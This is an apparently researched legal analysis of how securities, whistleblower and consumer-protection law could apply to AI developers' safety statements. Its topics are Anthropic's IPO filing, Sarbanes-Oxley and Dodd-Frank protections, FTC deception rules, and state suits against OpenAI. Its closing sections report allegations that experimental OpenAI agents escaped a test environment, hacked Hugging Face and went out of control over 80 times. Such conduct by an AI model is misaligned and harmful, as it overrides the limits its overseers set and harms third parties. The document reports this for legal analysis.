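| Nobody at Anthropic had actually made the determination. | The company would have invented a past event. |
| Anthropic had concluded that its current models already met the threshold. | Investors would have thought the change lay mostly in the future. |
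| Most of its internal forecasts pointed to a speed-up well below the threshold. | The determination would have lacked the basis that readers would assume it had. |
| Anthropic had already decided to delay its next model because of the threshold. | Its statement that it was still "evaluating the implications" would have been a half-truth. |

The second possibility is the hardest to judge from outside, because the measured speed-up was close to a factor of two and METR considered it very uncertain. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, published on November 9, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that this is compatible with the filing, since the card covers one model and the filing covers the company's overall progress.

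Outsiders can't check the forecasts. METR said that the information Anthropic's redactions kept it from communicating included forecasts for future models. Zinner adds that Anthropic did not tell investors which models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. These omissions aren't necessarily misleading, because the company made clear that it was talking about expectations. An employee with access to the forecasts would be much better able to judge.

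Investors might also have regarded the announcement as good news. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interpreted the October filing to mean that the company's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company will lose to its rivals if this plan fails. Meeting the threshold would then be both a safety warning and a sign of commercial progress. If a company exaggerated such progress to sell its shares, the resulting claim would resemble an AI-washing case more than the Vale case.

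Mowshowitz also thought the filing played down the danger considerably. It would be hard to base a fraud claim on this, because Anthropic explicitly mentioned existential risk and the law doesn't require a particular tone. An employee would need more definite evidence, such as an internal risk estimate that contradicted a published one.

Two features of an S-1 favour investors. Companies normally have some statutory protection from private suits over predictions if they include meaningful warnings, but Congress excluded initial public offerings, leaving only a weaker, court-developed protection. Under section 11 of the Securities Act, people who bought shares issued under a registration statement can also sue the company over a material misstatement in it without proving scienter. They can sue if the company omitted facts the law required it to include, so the *Macquarie* defence of pure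 silence is less useful here.

Liability under Section 11 depends on the registration statement as it stood when it took effect, so companies can correct earlier versions. If internal records showed that Anthropic had made its determination on October 30, the November 2 sentence about meeting the threshold "imminently" would have been misleading. But the company replaced that sentence before selling the shares, so investors in the offering would have had little basis for a claim.

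### Whether this makes everything securities fraud

As of early December 2026, investors seem not to have sued any frontier developer over its statements about catastrophic risk, though a suit could have gone unreported. Nonprofits brought the best-known recent case against the developers, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), under California consumer-protection law. The lack of investor suits is weak evidence about whether the statements have been truthful. OpenAI and Anthropic were private for most of their history. Investors also rarely sue when they have made money, and Anthropic's shares rose on their first day of trading.

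If such suits come, they will face the objection that "everything is securities fraud", a phrase that the Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine made popular. Almost any harmful conduct can lower a company's share price when it becomes public, and the company has usually said something reassuring beforehand, so lawyers can present the harm as a fraud on shareholders. Levine's examples include data breaches, sexual harassment and climate change, and an AI accident would easily fit the same pattern.

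The objection has some force. Damages go to shareholders, while the people hurt by the accident may get nothing. Since the company pays, much of the money also comes from its current shareholders. Judges and SEC staff who know about accounts would have to decide what counts as adequate testing for biological weapons risks, which California's lawmakers chose to leave largely to the developers. In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) similarly complains that the filing contains very little about the risks to everybody else.

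The usual reply is that the law already excludes most of these cases. The Supreme Court held in *Santa Fe Industries v. Green* (1977) that Rule 10b-5 covers deception but not mismanagement alone, so skipping a safety test does not by itself violate the rule. Courts have also become less willing to let investors rely on generic assurances. Goldman Sachs told investors that its clients' interests always came first, and investors sued after learning of its conflicts of interest. In 2021 the Supreme Court told the lower courts to consider how generic such statements were, and in 2023 an appeals court refused to let those investors sue as a class.

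That is a good answer to the claim that everything is fraud, but it doesn't address who gets the money. That problem matters much less for an employee who reports a false safety claim to the SEC, because the employee isn't asking for damages on behalf of shareholders. The SEC also only has to compare what the company told investors with the company's records, without deciding how much testing is enough.

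The focus on investors leaves a large gap. If a developer told investors that it had skipped the biological-weapons test and was letting staff use the model anyway, it would not have deceived them, and an employee would have no securities fraud to report, however dangerous the model was.

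## Protection for employees who report safety misstatements to securities regulators

Two federal statutes protect employees who report that their company has misled investors about safety. Section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees who complain internally, but mainly at companies listed on a stock market. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 covers private companies too, but protects only employees who have reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission.

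| | Sarbanes-Oxley, section 806 | Dodd-Frank |
|---|---|---|
| What the employee can report | Mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, a breach of any SEC rule, or a breach of federal law on shareholder fraud | A possible violation of securities law |
| To whom | A supervisor, an internal investigator, a federal agency or Congress | The SEC, in writing, before the retaliation |
| Whose employees | Listed companies, subsidiaries in their consolidated accounts, and some contractors | Any employer |
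| How to claim | A complaint to the Labor Department within 180 days | A lawsuit in federal court, usually within six years |
| Back pay | Lost pay with interest | Twice the lost pay with interest |
| Can the employer force arbitration? | No | Usually yes |

Under section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, reproduced in full in OSHA's *Sarbanes Oxley Act (SOX)*, employees file complaints with OSHA, which is part of the Labor Department. If the department has not made a final decision after 180 days, the employee can take the case to a federal jury. Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank both offer reinstatement and legal costs, as PolicyRisk's *Title 15, §78u–6* notes for Dodd-Frank.

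An engineer who earned $400,000 a year and spent 18 months out of work could recover $600,000 under Sarbanes-Oxley or $1.2 million under Dodd-Frank, plus interest. Reinstatement might be worth more than either, because AI companies pay much of their staff's income in shares that vest over several years.

### Internal complaints at a listed company

Section 806 does not protect leaks to the press. Two Boeing auditors told a Seattle newspaper about weaknesses in the company's financial controls, and Boeing fired them. In 2011 the Ninth Circuit held that the statute did not protect them. Reports to nonprofits that test AI models aren't protected either, because those nonprofits aren't among the recipients the statute lists.

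If the employee told the right person, the next dispute is usually about why the company fired them. Trevor Murray, a research strategist at the bank UBS, had to certify that his reports reflected his own independent views. He told his supervisor that colleagues on the trading desk were pressing him to slant the reports. UBS fired him in February 2012 and said it was cutting costs.

In *Murray v. UBS* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that an employee must show that the report contributed to the dismissal, but doesn't have to prove that the employer meant to retaliate. The company must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired the employee anyway. This would help a safety researcher whose complaint contributed to their dismissal, even if their managers sincerely found them disruptive. Murray still hasn't clearly won his case, because an appeals court ordered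 a new trial in 2025 over a separate flaw in the jury instructions.

Section 806 can also protect employees of a listed company's contractors, as the Supreme Court held by six votes to three in *Lawson v. FMR* (2014). The case concerned two former employees of private firms that managed and advised Fidelity's mutual funds. The funds were public companies but had no employees of their own. If the statute had covered only public companies' staff, hardly anyone in a position to report a fraud on the funds' investors would have been protected.

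For AI, this could matter most to outside testers. If a listed developer hires a private firm to test a model and then misreports the result to investors, the testing firm may be barred from firing a tester who reports the misstatement to their own manager. The Court did not decide how far its ruling extends, and some lower courts have since limited it to work that the contractor does for the listed company.

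### Whether the fraud has to concern shareholders

The list in section 806 ends with "any provision of Federal law relating to fraud against shareholders". Courts have disagreed about whether the reference to shareholder fraud limits only that last item or the whole list.

A hospital group might ask whether a developer has tested a model for biological-weapons risk, and sign a $10 million contract after the developer falsely emails back that it has. This could be wire fraud, which means using electronic communications to get money or property through false statements. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court held that inducing someone to sign a contract through a material lie can be wire fraud even if the liar didn't intend to cause a financial loss, so it might not matter that the model works well. But on the narrow reading of section 806, an employee who reported the email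 would have no protection because the victim is a customer.

The Labor Department's review board leaned towards the narrow reading in 2006 but rejected it in 2011. The federal appeals court in Denver also rejected it in 2013, in a case about a Lockheed Martin employee who had reported an executive's suspected misuse of company money.

The broad reading fits the text better. The list includes bank fraud, whose victims are banks, so it would be strange to cover it only when it also defrauded shareholders. But the Supreme Court hasn't settled the question, so an employee who can also identify a misled investor should do so.

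Even whistleblower lawyers sometimes leave out section 806's protection for reporting fraud against customers. *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), written by two such lawyers, says the section covers securities fraud, shareholder fraud and SEC rules at AI companies, but doesn't mention mail, wire or bank fraud.

### From a safety warning to a reported misstatement

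The developer in the earlier example skipped a biological-weapons test that its framework promised. If the developer is a listed company, an employee could describe the skipped test to a manager in several ways, with quite different results.

| What the employee writes | Violation listed in section 806 | Likely protection under section 806 |
|---|---|---|
| "This model might help someone make a biological weapon." | None | None |
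| "We skipped the biological test that our framework promises." | None, because SB 53 is a state law | Probably none |
| "We skipped the test, but told a customer we had run it so that they would sign." | Wire fraud | Yes, on the broad reading |
| "We skipped the test, but the report we gave investors says we ran it." | Securities fraud | Probably yes |

The employee must sincerely believe that the conduct they report is a listed violation, and that belief must be reasonable for someone with their training and knowledge, but they don't have to cite a statute or be right about the law.

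Calling a safety problem "fraud" isn't enough to protect the employee who reports it, though. Christian Nielsen, a fire-safety engineer at the listed construction company AECOM, complained that a colleague was marking designs as approved without reviewing them. After AECOM dismissed him, he argued that he had reported shareholder fraud. In 2014 a federal appeals court in New York ruled against him because he hadn't given enough reason to think that these reviews mattered to the shareholders of such a large company.

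That is uncomfortably close to a skipped AI test. An employee of an AI company would have a stronger claim if they could identify the false statement, who received it and why it mattered to the recipients. They must also raise something like this before the company fires them. If their original email was only about danger, a lawyer can't turn it into a report of fraud afterwards.

An employee at a listed company may be protected for reporting a violation of any SEC rule, even if it doesn't involve fraud. One rule requires listed companies to have procedures for getting important information to the people who write their public filings. In 2023 the video-game company Activision Blizzard paid $35 million to settle SEC charges, including that it lacked adequate procedures for collecting complaints about workplace misconduct and deciding whether investors needed to know about them. The company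 settled without admitting or denying the findings.

If a listed developer had no way to get its safety team's findings to the people who draft its risk warnings, an employee could report that gap without showing that anyone had lied. This argument is untested for AI safety, and SEC Commissioner Hester Peirce dissented from the Activision settlement.

### Why Dodd-Frank requires a report to the SEC

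Paul Somers was a vice president at Digital Realty, a listed company that owns data centres. He told senior managers, but not the SEC, about suspected violations of securities law, and the company fired him soon afterwards. He had missed the 180-day deadline for a Sarbanes-Oxley complaint, so he sued under Dodd-Frank.

The Supreme Court unanimously ruled against Somers in *Digital Realty v. Somers* (2018) because Dodd-Frank defines a whistleblower as someone who has given information to the SEC. An employee who goes to their manager first therefore has no protection under the statute if the company retaliates before they report to the SEC.

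Dodd-Frank's definition of a whistleblower is not limited to employees of listed companies. The Center for AI Policy's *OpenAI Employees File Complaint Alleging Violations of SEC Regulations* (2024) states that neither statute can protect staff at private AI companies. That is mostly right about section 806 but wrong about Dodd-Frank. A private developer can defraud its investors, and an employee who reports this to the SEC is a whistleblower under Dodd-Frank.

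Employees of private companies may still be unprotected if their employer doesn't know they reported to the SEC. Suppose an employee writes to the SEC on Monday and complains to their manager on Tuesday, and the company, unaware of the letter, fires them on Wednesday for the complaint. At a listed company, Dodd-Frank would probably protect them, because it also covers internal complaints that Sarbanes-Oxley protects. At a private company, Sarbanes-Oxley usually doesn't protect the complaint, and the employer can say it didn't fire them over a letter it didn't know about. The employee may be safer if the company knows about the SEC report, although telling it has risks of its own.

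### What a stock market listing changes

As of December 2026, section 806 covers staff at two of the three best-known AI start-ups.

| Developer | Status | Does section 806 protect internal complaints? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Trading on Nasdaq since November 19, 2026 | Yes |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, which went public in June 2026 | Yes |
| OpenAI | Private, with a confidential draft filing since June 2026 | Generally no |

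Google, Microsoft and Meta were already publicly traded, so the statute also covers employees at their AI laboratories in the United States. It probably doesn't cover people who work abroad, including Google DeepMind's many researchers in London.

Section 806 applies to a company only once it has registered its securities or has a duty to file public reports. Submitting a confidential draft registration statement meets neither condition. An Anthropic employee who complained internally and lost their job in September 2026 therefore couldn't use section 806, but one who complained and lost their job that December could.

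OpenAI's employees still lack federal protection for raising safety misstatements internally, and they may have to wait some time for it because the company has delayed going public. *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that the company said in June that some of the things it wanted to do were "likely easier as a private company". In September Sam Altman, its chief executive, ruled out a listing in 2026. *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026) reports him saying that "given everything happening with safety", this would be an ill-advised moment to go public. For now, employees seeking protection would have to go to the SEC or rely on California law.

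An OpenAI employee could try two other arguments, though neither is strong. The first is that OpenAI is a covered affiliate of Microsoft, which owns a large stake in it. This is hard to argue because Microsoft doesn't consolidate OpenAI's accounts. The second is that OpenAI might count as a contractor under *Lawson* because it sells services to Microsoft and other listed companies. This argument would help most if the employee had reported a fraud on the listed company's own investors.

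Going public also affects whether a safety lapse is material. CBS News reported that Anthropic's value briefly passed $2 trillion on its first day of trading. A company that large can easily argue, as in Nielsen's case, that one missing test was too minor for investors to care about. But a 1% fall in its share price would cost shareholders $20 billion, so a drop when the truth came out would be strong evidence that they did care.

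### How much the SEC pays for a tip

The SEC also pays people for useful tips. If the sanctions in a case exceed $1 million, the award is between 10 and 30 percent of the money the SEC collects, which may be less than the amount it orders. If it collected a settlement the size of Vale's $55.9 million, the award would be about $5.6 million to $16.8 million.

A smaller case can bring a whistleblower a larger award than a bigger one. Under SEC rules, a whistleblower presumptively gets the full 30 percent of sanctions if the largest possible award isn't expected to exceed $5 million, which means sanctions of up to about $16.7 million. The presumptive award on $15 million is therefore $4.5 million, while a 15 percent award on $20 million would be $3 million.

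The whistleblower doesn't have to be an employee or have lost a job. They must volunteer original information, from their own knowledge or analysis, that contributes to a successful case. In principle, an outside group that compared a developer's system cards with its statements to investors could qualify.

The SEC can reduce an award if the whistleblower waited too long to report or took part in the misconduct. Its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) records eight reductions for delay and four for involvement. An AI company employee who signed the false safety report, or who held back the evidence until their shares had vested, might receive less. The SEC doesn't require employees to report internally first, but it can increase the award if they do.

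Few people who send tips to the SEC receive an award. In the year to September 2025, the agency received about 27,000 tips, some 12,000 of them from two people, and awarded just over $60 million to 48 whistleblowers. It had awarded $255 million the year before, according to Outten & Golden's *A Year of Change, A Year in Review* (2026).

In the next three months, the SEC denied all 24 claims it decided (Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*). In April 2026 it awarded more than $50 million to one person whose tip concerned a company that had misled investors about the success of one of its units (Bloomberg Law's *SEC Awards Whistleblower Over $50 Million for Enforcement Tip* (2026)). That award almost equalled the previous year's total. A safety employee probably shouldn't count on an award when deciding whether they can afford to lose their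 job.

### The complaint about OpenAI's employee agreements

SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede a person from contacting the SEC about a possible violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. In early July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the SEC that the company's agreements did this. According to the Center for AI Policy, they alleged that the agreements:

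- prohibited staff from telling the SEC about securities violations;
- made them give up their right to whistleblower awards;
- required them to tell OpenAI if they contacted government regulators.

The complaint was about silencing staff, so the SEC could have acted on it without deciding whether OpenAI had misled anyone about safety. OpenAI's private status wouldn't have prevented a case. In 2023, Monolith Resources, a private energy company, paid $225,000 because its separation agreements made departing staff give up any SEC whistleblower award.

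The SEC appears to have announced no action against OpenAI over the complaint. It doesn't usually announce when it closes an investigation, so outsiders can't tell whether it cleared the company, dropped the matter or is still investigating. OpenAI had already removed the ban on criticism from its standard exit agreement in May 2024, but changing the agreement doesn't remove any liability for the earlier version.

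In May 2026, the SEC penalized the sportswear retailer Foot Locker $148,000 over a similar waiver of whistleblower awards, even though the company had removed it from its templates by June 2024, before SEC staff contacted it, according to Regulatory Oversight's *SEC Foot Locker Order Underscores Continued Focus on Whistleblower Protections* (2026). The SEC generally has five years to seek penalties, so it could still act until early 2029 on an agreement that OpenAI used in early 2024.

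The SEC seems to have made these cases a much lower priority, though it hasn't quite abandoned them. It brought a steady stream under Gary Gensler, but only one small case, the Foot Locker order, in 13 months under Paul Atkins, who succeeded him as chairman in April 2025. Regulatory Oversight, however, sees that order as evidence that the SEC will continue to prioritise these cases. Penalties of this size are also too low to produce an award for the person who reports the agreement.

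Section 806 also covers reports that a company has broken this SEC rule. It can therefore protect an employee of a listed developer who tells a manager that the company's exit agreement discourages people from contacting the SEC, even if the company has made no false statements to investors.

### The SEC's appetite for safety cases

The SEC started 16 cases against public companies and their subsidiaries in the year to September 2026, down from 56 the year before and the fewest since at least 2010, according to *SEC enforcement against public companies hits record low under Atkins* (Randall, 2026). Eight of the 16 involved what companies had reported or disclosed, the kind of allegation that a false safety statement would raise.

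The median monetary settlement in these cases was $1 million, and whistleblowers can receive an award only if sanctions exceed that amount. So in roughly half of the settlements that included money, a whistleblower would probably have received nothing.

The agency disputes that these numbers measure its success. When the SEC (2026) published its results in November, it emphasised the severity of misconduct, harm to investors and the accountability of individuals. WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) warns companies not to relax, because the SEC's leaders see the past year as a starting point and want staff to open more cases that fit their priorities.

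Those priorities include AI, but mostly AI-washing. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026) counted only one AI-related fraud case under Atkins by the end of March, despite the specialist unit the SEC had created a year earlier. The SEC ranks cases by investor harm, so a skipped biological test that cost investors nothing would be a poor fit. The agency would probably be more interested if a false claim about the test had helped sell billions of dollars of shares to the public.

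Debevoise also points out that the time limit for fraud cases will outlast the current administration. For a false statement made to investors in November 2026, the SEC could generally seek penalties until November 2031, nearly three years after the next president takes office. An employee fired for writing to the SEC can also sue for retaliation under Dodd-Frank, even if the agency never opened an investigation.

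## Safety promises as deceptive or unfair business practices

A developer can tell its investors the truth about a skipped safety test but mislead its customers. Securities law may not cover that deception, but consumer-protection law can. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces, forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) forbids more kinds of misconduct than Section 5 and lets more people sue.

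### Deception and unfairness under the FTC Act

The FTC still uses the test for deception that it attached to one of its decisions in 1984. The test has three parts:

1. A company makes a representation, leaves something out or does something that is likely to mislead.
2. It would mislead a consumer who was acting reasonably in the circumstances.
3. It is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what the consumer buys or does.

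The FTC doesn't have to prove the company meant to deceive anyone, or that anyone lost money. It presumes express claims are material, and generally treats health and safety claims as material too. An employee who reports a false safety claim as consumer deception therefore doesn't need evidence of what executives knew, which is often the hardest thing to find in a securities case.

A business practice can be unfair even if the company made no false statement about it. Under a definition that Congress adopted in 1994, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, they can't reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh the injury.

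The word "likely" makes unfairness harder to use for reporting an AI danger than it first seems. Nobody knows whether the model that missed its biological-weapons test in the earlier example is dangerous, so it is hard to show that injury is likely. It is much easier to prove that a developer falsely claimed to have run the test.

### Privacy promises as the precedent

The FTC has enforced voluntary promises since the late 1990s, when it began to sue companies that broke their own privacy policies. Few American companies then had a legal duty to publish a privacy policy, but if a company published one and didn't follow it, the FTC treated the policy as a false statement about how the company handled data.

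The same rule applied to promises to follow an outside standard. Under the Safe Harbor arrangement, which began in 2000, American companies could receive personal data from the European Union if they certified that they followed a set of privacy principles. A similar scheme called Privacy Shield replaced it in 2016. Joining either scheme was voluntary, but falsely claiming to belong or comply could violate section 5.

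Google's case shows how these actions usually develop. In February 2010 Google launched Buzz, a social network inside Gmail. Google's privacy policy had promised to ask for consent before using people's information for a new purpose. The FTC alleged that Google had used Gmail customers' information to build the network without asking, and had also misrepresented its compliance with Safe Harbor. Google settled in 2011 under an order that imposed no fine but required it to run a privacy programme and have independent assessors check it for 20 years. In 2012 it paid $22.5 million to settle allegations that it had broken the order by misleading users of Apple's Safari browser about tracking.

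The other case involved business customers. RagingWire, a data-centre company, let its Privacy Shield certification lapse in January 2018 but continued to claim membership until that October. The FTC also alleged that the company had failed to meet some of the scheme's requirements while it was a member. RagingWire contested the case, then settled in 2020. The settlement barred further false claims about such schemes but included no fine.

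The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first violation of section 5, but breaking an FTC order can cost more than $50,000 per violation. A developer caught making one false safety claim would probably have to sign an order. The order could still be useful, since the FTC could use it to require outside assessments of the developer's safety programme, much as it did with Google.

This precedent fits a safety framework well in one respect, because it could cover a commitment that the company meant to keep when it made it. The FTC usually reads "we do not share your data" as a description of what the company does, so the statement becomes false when the practice changes. "We test every model before our staff use it" could become false in the same way. Under Rule 10b-5, by contrast, a promise about the future is fraudulent only if the company never meant to keep it.

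Materiality is harder to show for safety promises than for privacy policies, because a privacy policy describes what will happen to customers' own data, while a promise to test for biological weapons mostly protects people who may never use the product.

### The FTC's approach to AI in 2026

Nothing in section 5 exempts AI. Sayyed (2026), in comments to the FTC for the think tank TechFreedom, calls this settled and cites four earlier cases about what AI products could do. In one, Workado advertised its AI-text detector as 98% accurate, but the FTC said independent testing found it to be 53% accurate.

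Of the four cases, the closest to AI safety involved Evolv, which sold AI weapons scanners to schools. The FTC alleged that Evolv had exaggerated how reliably the scanners found weapons, and noted that they had missed a seven-inch knife that a student then used in a stabbing. The 2024 settlement let some schools cancel their contracts. Evolv's customers were buying safety, so its claims clearly mattered to them.

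The agency has since changed direction more than once. In December 2025 it cancelled an order against Rytr, an AI writing service, saying the order burdened innovation. On July 1, 2026, it proposed a policy statement about companies that steer their models' answers for undisclosed ideological reasons. Both of its commissioners voted to seek comments on the draft (FTC, 2026). According to the *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (FTC, 2026), such steering can deceive consumers who expect accurate answers, even if the company is trying to comply with a state law. A company may be able to avoid deceiving them by disclosing its aims truthfully.

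Steptoe's *FTC proposes policy statement addressing AI accuracy under state AI laws* points out that the proposal would extend the concept of deception from claims about AI products to the design of the models. If the FTC accepts that customers can have unstated expectations about accuracy, it would be awkward to deny that they can have them about basic safety too. But the draft is about a model's answers, and it would be a stretch to treat it as a policy on catastrophic risk.

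The draft also asserts that federal law displaces state AI laws that conflict with it, and names Colorado's as an example. TechFreedom (2026) had argued in March that section 5, by its own terms, overrides no state law. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, went further and argued that companies are more likely to deceive consumers by breaking state AI laws than by complying with them. That is clearly true of a developer that claims to follow its SB 53 framework and doesn't, but less obviously true of one that breaks the framework and says nothing.

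The FTC became more interested in safety after the summer's hacking incidents. Associated Press' *FTC is Investigating OpenAI and Anthropic Over Possible risks to Consumers* (2026) reported on September 30 that a spokesperson had confirmed an investigation of AI companies. In October the agency subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer-protection violations (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026).

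*The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that each subpoena runs to over 50 pages and covers safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials as well as records of the incidents. The FTC would need this combination for a deception case, because it could compare what the companies told customers with what they did. Curi's source also said that the FTC planned to make senior executives testify. Although the FTC is still only investigating, its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has a good deal of political support for pursuing the labs because he co-chairs President Trump's new Super Intelligence Force.

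### California's Unfair Competition Law

The UCL forbids business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. Any one of the three is enough.

Under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), a business practice is "unlawful" if it violates another law. Lawyers call this borrowing, because the court takes the rule from the other law and applies the UCL's remedies. The other law doesn't need its own enforcement clause. AB 2013, the California training-data law that xAI is challenging, has none, so LawAI, a legal research institute, expects it to be enforced through the UCL.

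A UCL claim can presumably borrow SB 53 too. A large developer that breaks its own framework would then violate both laws, even if it had said nothing false. Only the Attorney General can sue for SB 53's own penalty, but other people might be able to base a UCL claim on a violation of SB 53. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), the California Supreme Court let customers base a UCL claim on a federal banking law after Congress had removed their right to sue under it. A court might allow the same with SB 53, unless it decided that lawmakers had meant to leave all enforcement to the Attorney General.

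A practice can be "fraudulent" under the UCL without proof of fraud in the ordinary sense. It only has to be likely to deceive members of the public, whatever the company intended. SB 53's good-faith exemption applies to its own ban on false statements and doesn't clearly permit them under other laws, so a developer could have a defence under SB 53 but not under the UCL.

"Unfair" is the vaguest branch. California courts have used at least three tests for it in consumer cases: whether the practice's harm outweighs its benefits, whether it offends a policy expressed in another law, and whether it meets the FTC's definition of unfairness. An employee is better off relying on one of the other two branches if either fits.

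| Who sues | What they must show besides the violation | What they can get |
|---|---|---|
| The FTC, under section 5 | Nothing more | An order, but usually no fine for a first violation |
| The Attorney General or a local prosecutor, under the UCL | Nothing more | An injunction, restitution and up to $2,500 per violation |
| A private person or organisation, under the UCL | That the practice cost them money or property | An injunction and restitution, but not damages |

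A court can count each misleading communication as a separate violation, and 400 violations at the $2,500 maximum would reach SB 53's limit of $1 million. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld a penalty of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had set the penalty at $1,250 for each of roughly 242,000 violations. A false sentence in one safety report might count as one violation or as thousands, depending on how many customers received it.

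For the missing biological-weapons test, the result depends mainly on whether the developer says anything.

| Rule | The developer skips the test and says nothing | The developer also claims to have run it |
|---|---|---|
| Section 5, deception | No violation, unless an earlier claim to test every model is still public | Probably a violation, if the claim matters to customers |
| Section 5, unfairness | Hard to show, because nobody knows how dangerous the model is | Equally hard |
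| UCL, unlawful | A violation, if SB 53 required the developer to follow its framework | A violation |
| UCL, fraudulent | No violation, unless an earlier claim is still public | Probably a violation |

The fraudulent branch helps most where SB 53 doesn't apply. It covers developers with little revenue, and false claims about risks that are serious but not catastrophic, such as a chatbot's effect on teenagers.

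### Florida's suit over ChatGPT's safety

On June 1, 2026, Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a Highlands County state court over claims of that kind. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports ten legal claims, including breaches of the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, negligence, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. Florida wants an injunction, damages, the profits from the alleged misconduct and penalties of up to $10,000 per violation.

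The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) argues that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe and reliable while knowing that it was neither. It alleges that ChatGPT encouraged suicide, helped mass shooters and addicted children. It quotes marketing in which OpenAI called safety "core to our mission", assured parents that ChatGPT was safe for teenagers, and promoted it for tasks from farm management to healthcare. The state also complains that some advertisements didn't mention that ChatGPT can be wrong.

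The claim about teenagers is the most useful to the state because it describes a product to parents deciding whether their children should use it. An employee who knew that OpenAI's own tests contradicted the claim would have strong evidence of deception, but the sentence about the company's mission proves very little.

Florida disclaimed any federal claims, presumably to keep the case in state court. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI has publicly defended itself against suits of this kind by saying it has built protections for children and continues to improve them. Boone counted at least eight states suing over the chatbot by mid-November. Several of them had filed a joint action on October 14. OpenAI can also point out that Florida's consumer statute excludes claims for personal injury or death, though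 the state can reply that it is punishing deceptive marketing. No court appears to have ruled on the main claims by early December.

Florida's case therefore tests consumer safety claims, not frontier AI frameworks. Even if Florida won completely, the case would not settle whether a false claim about biological-weapons testing misleads consumers.

### The nonprofits' suit against five developers

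On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits filed suit in San Francisco under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. The nonprofits want the court to stop further development of the most advanced models. Their argument relies partly on public warnings by the companies' own leaders that the technology could threaten humanity.

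This claim is more about dangerous conduct than about lies. If a developer warns people about a danger and carries on, its warnings don't show that it misled anyone, because they disclose the danger. They are better evidence that the developer knew about the risk, which could help the nonprofits argue that continuing was unfair.

The nonprofits also have to show that they lost money or property, a requirement voters added in 2004. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that an organisation can meet it by diverting staff time to counter a practice that threatens its mission, as long as the work wasn't just preparation for the lawsuit. Public Citizen could probably identify such work. Persuading a judge to halt an industry is much harder, because an injunction under the UCL has to address a particular unlawful, unfair or fraudulent practice. Congress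 and the states have also chosen to regulate frontier development instead of banning it.

The developers will probably make that argument, but they had barely had time to respond by early December, and the court had apparently not ruled. A defeat for the nonprofits would not necessarily rule out a report by an employee, because a court could refuse to stop AI development and still accept that a specific false claim about a safety test violates the UCL.

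### California's suit against OpenAI

Four days later, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, filed a narrower case that relies more on what the company told people. It concerns the July hack of Hugging Face, in which experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment, and similar incidents that OpenAI and others have since identified. Bonta's office opened an investigation and subpoenaed OpenAI. The office was also monitoring the whole industry's compliance with California law, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026).

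In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state says that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. It alleges that OpenAI in fact:

- deliberately left out or removed safeguards while it trained and experimented with its models;
- ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before the hack, that its agents had left the test environment;
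- learned about the hack only when Hugging Face told it, days later;
- "failed to comply with its own internal policies".

The state treats the broken policies mainly as evidence. Breaking an internal policy isn't necessarily illegal, but it can show that a public assurance was false. An employee can use the same reasoning, and would be in a much better position than the state to know what those policies required.

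The complaint also says that OpenAI told the Attorney General's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026), a summary of Guardian and BBC reports, attributes a count of 80 "loss of control" incidents to Bonta and notes that the Guardian didn't explain it. The count doesn't show how serious the incidents were, but OpenAI says that most of the cases it has identified were of low severity, with little or no impact.

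OpenAI's main public response is that the state has singled it out over a problem that every major lab has found. That isn't a defence to deception, because a false assurance is still false if competitors have the same problem. OpenAI also says it has been transparent since the hack, but *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state accuses it of answering subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted messages. Whichever account is right, a state with subpoena power says it can't find out what happened, which makes an insider's report more valuable.

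The state wants changes to OpenAI's practices, civil penalties and the profits from the alleged misconduct. Bot Mutiny found no report of a ruling or of a formal answer from OpenAI by November 17.

### Why the state may have chosen older law than SB 53

The complaint's title page cites only the UCL and the public-nuisance statute. The introduction accuses OpenAI of misleading the public and breaking its own policies, both of which SB 53 addresses, but doesn't mention SB 53. This suggests that the state considers the older laws stronger or more convenient, though it may still use SB 53, because a UCL claim can borrow that law without listing it as a separate basis for the suit.

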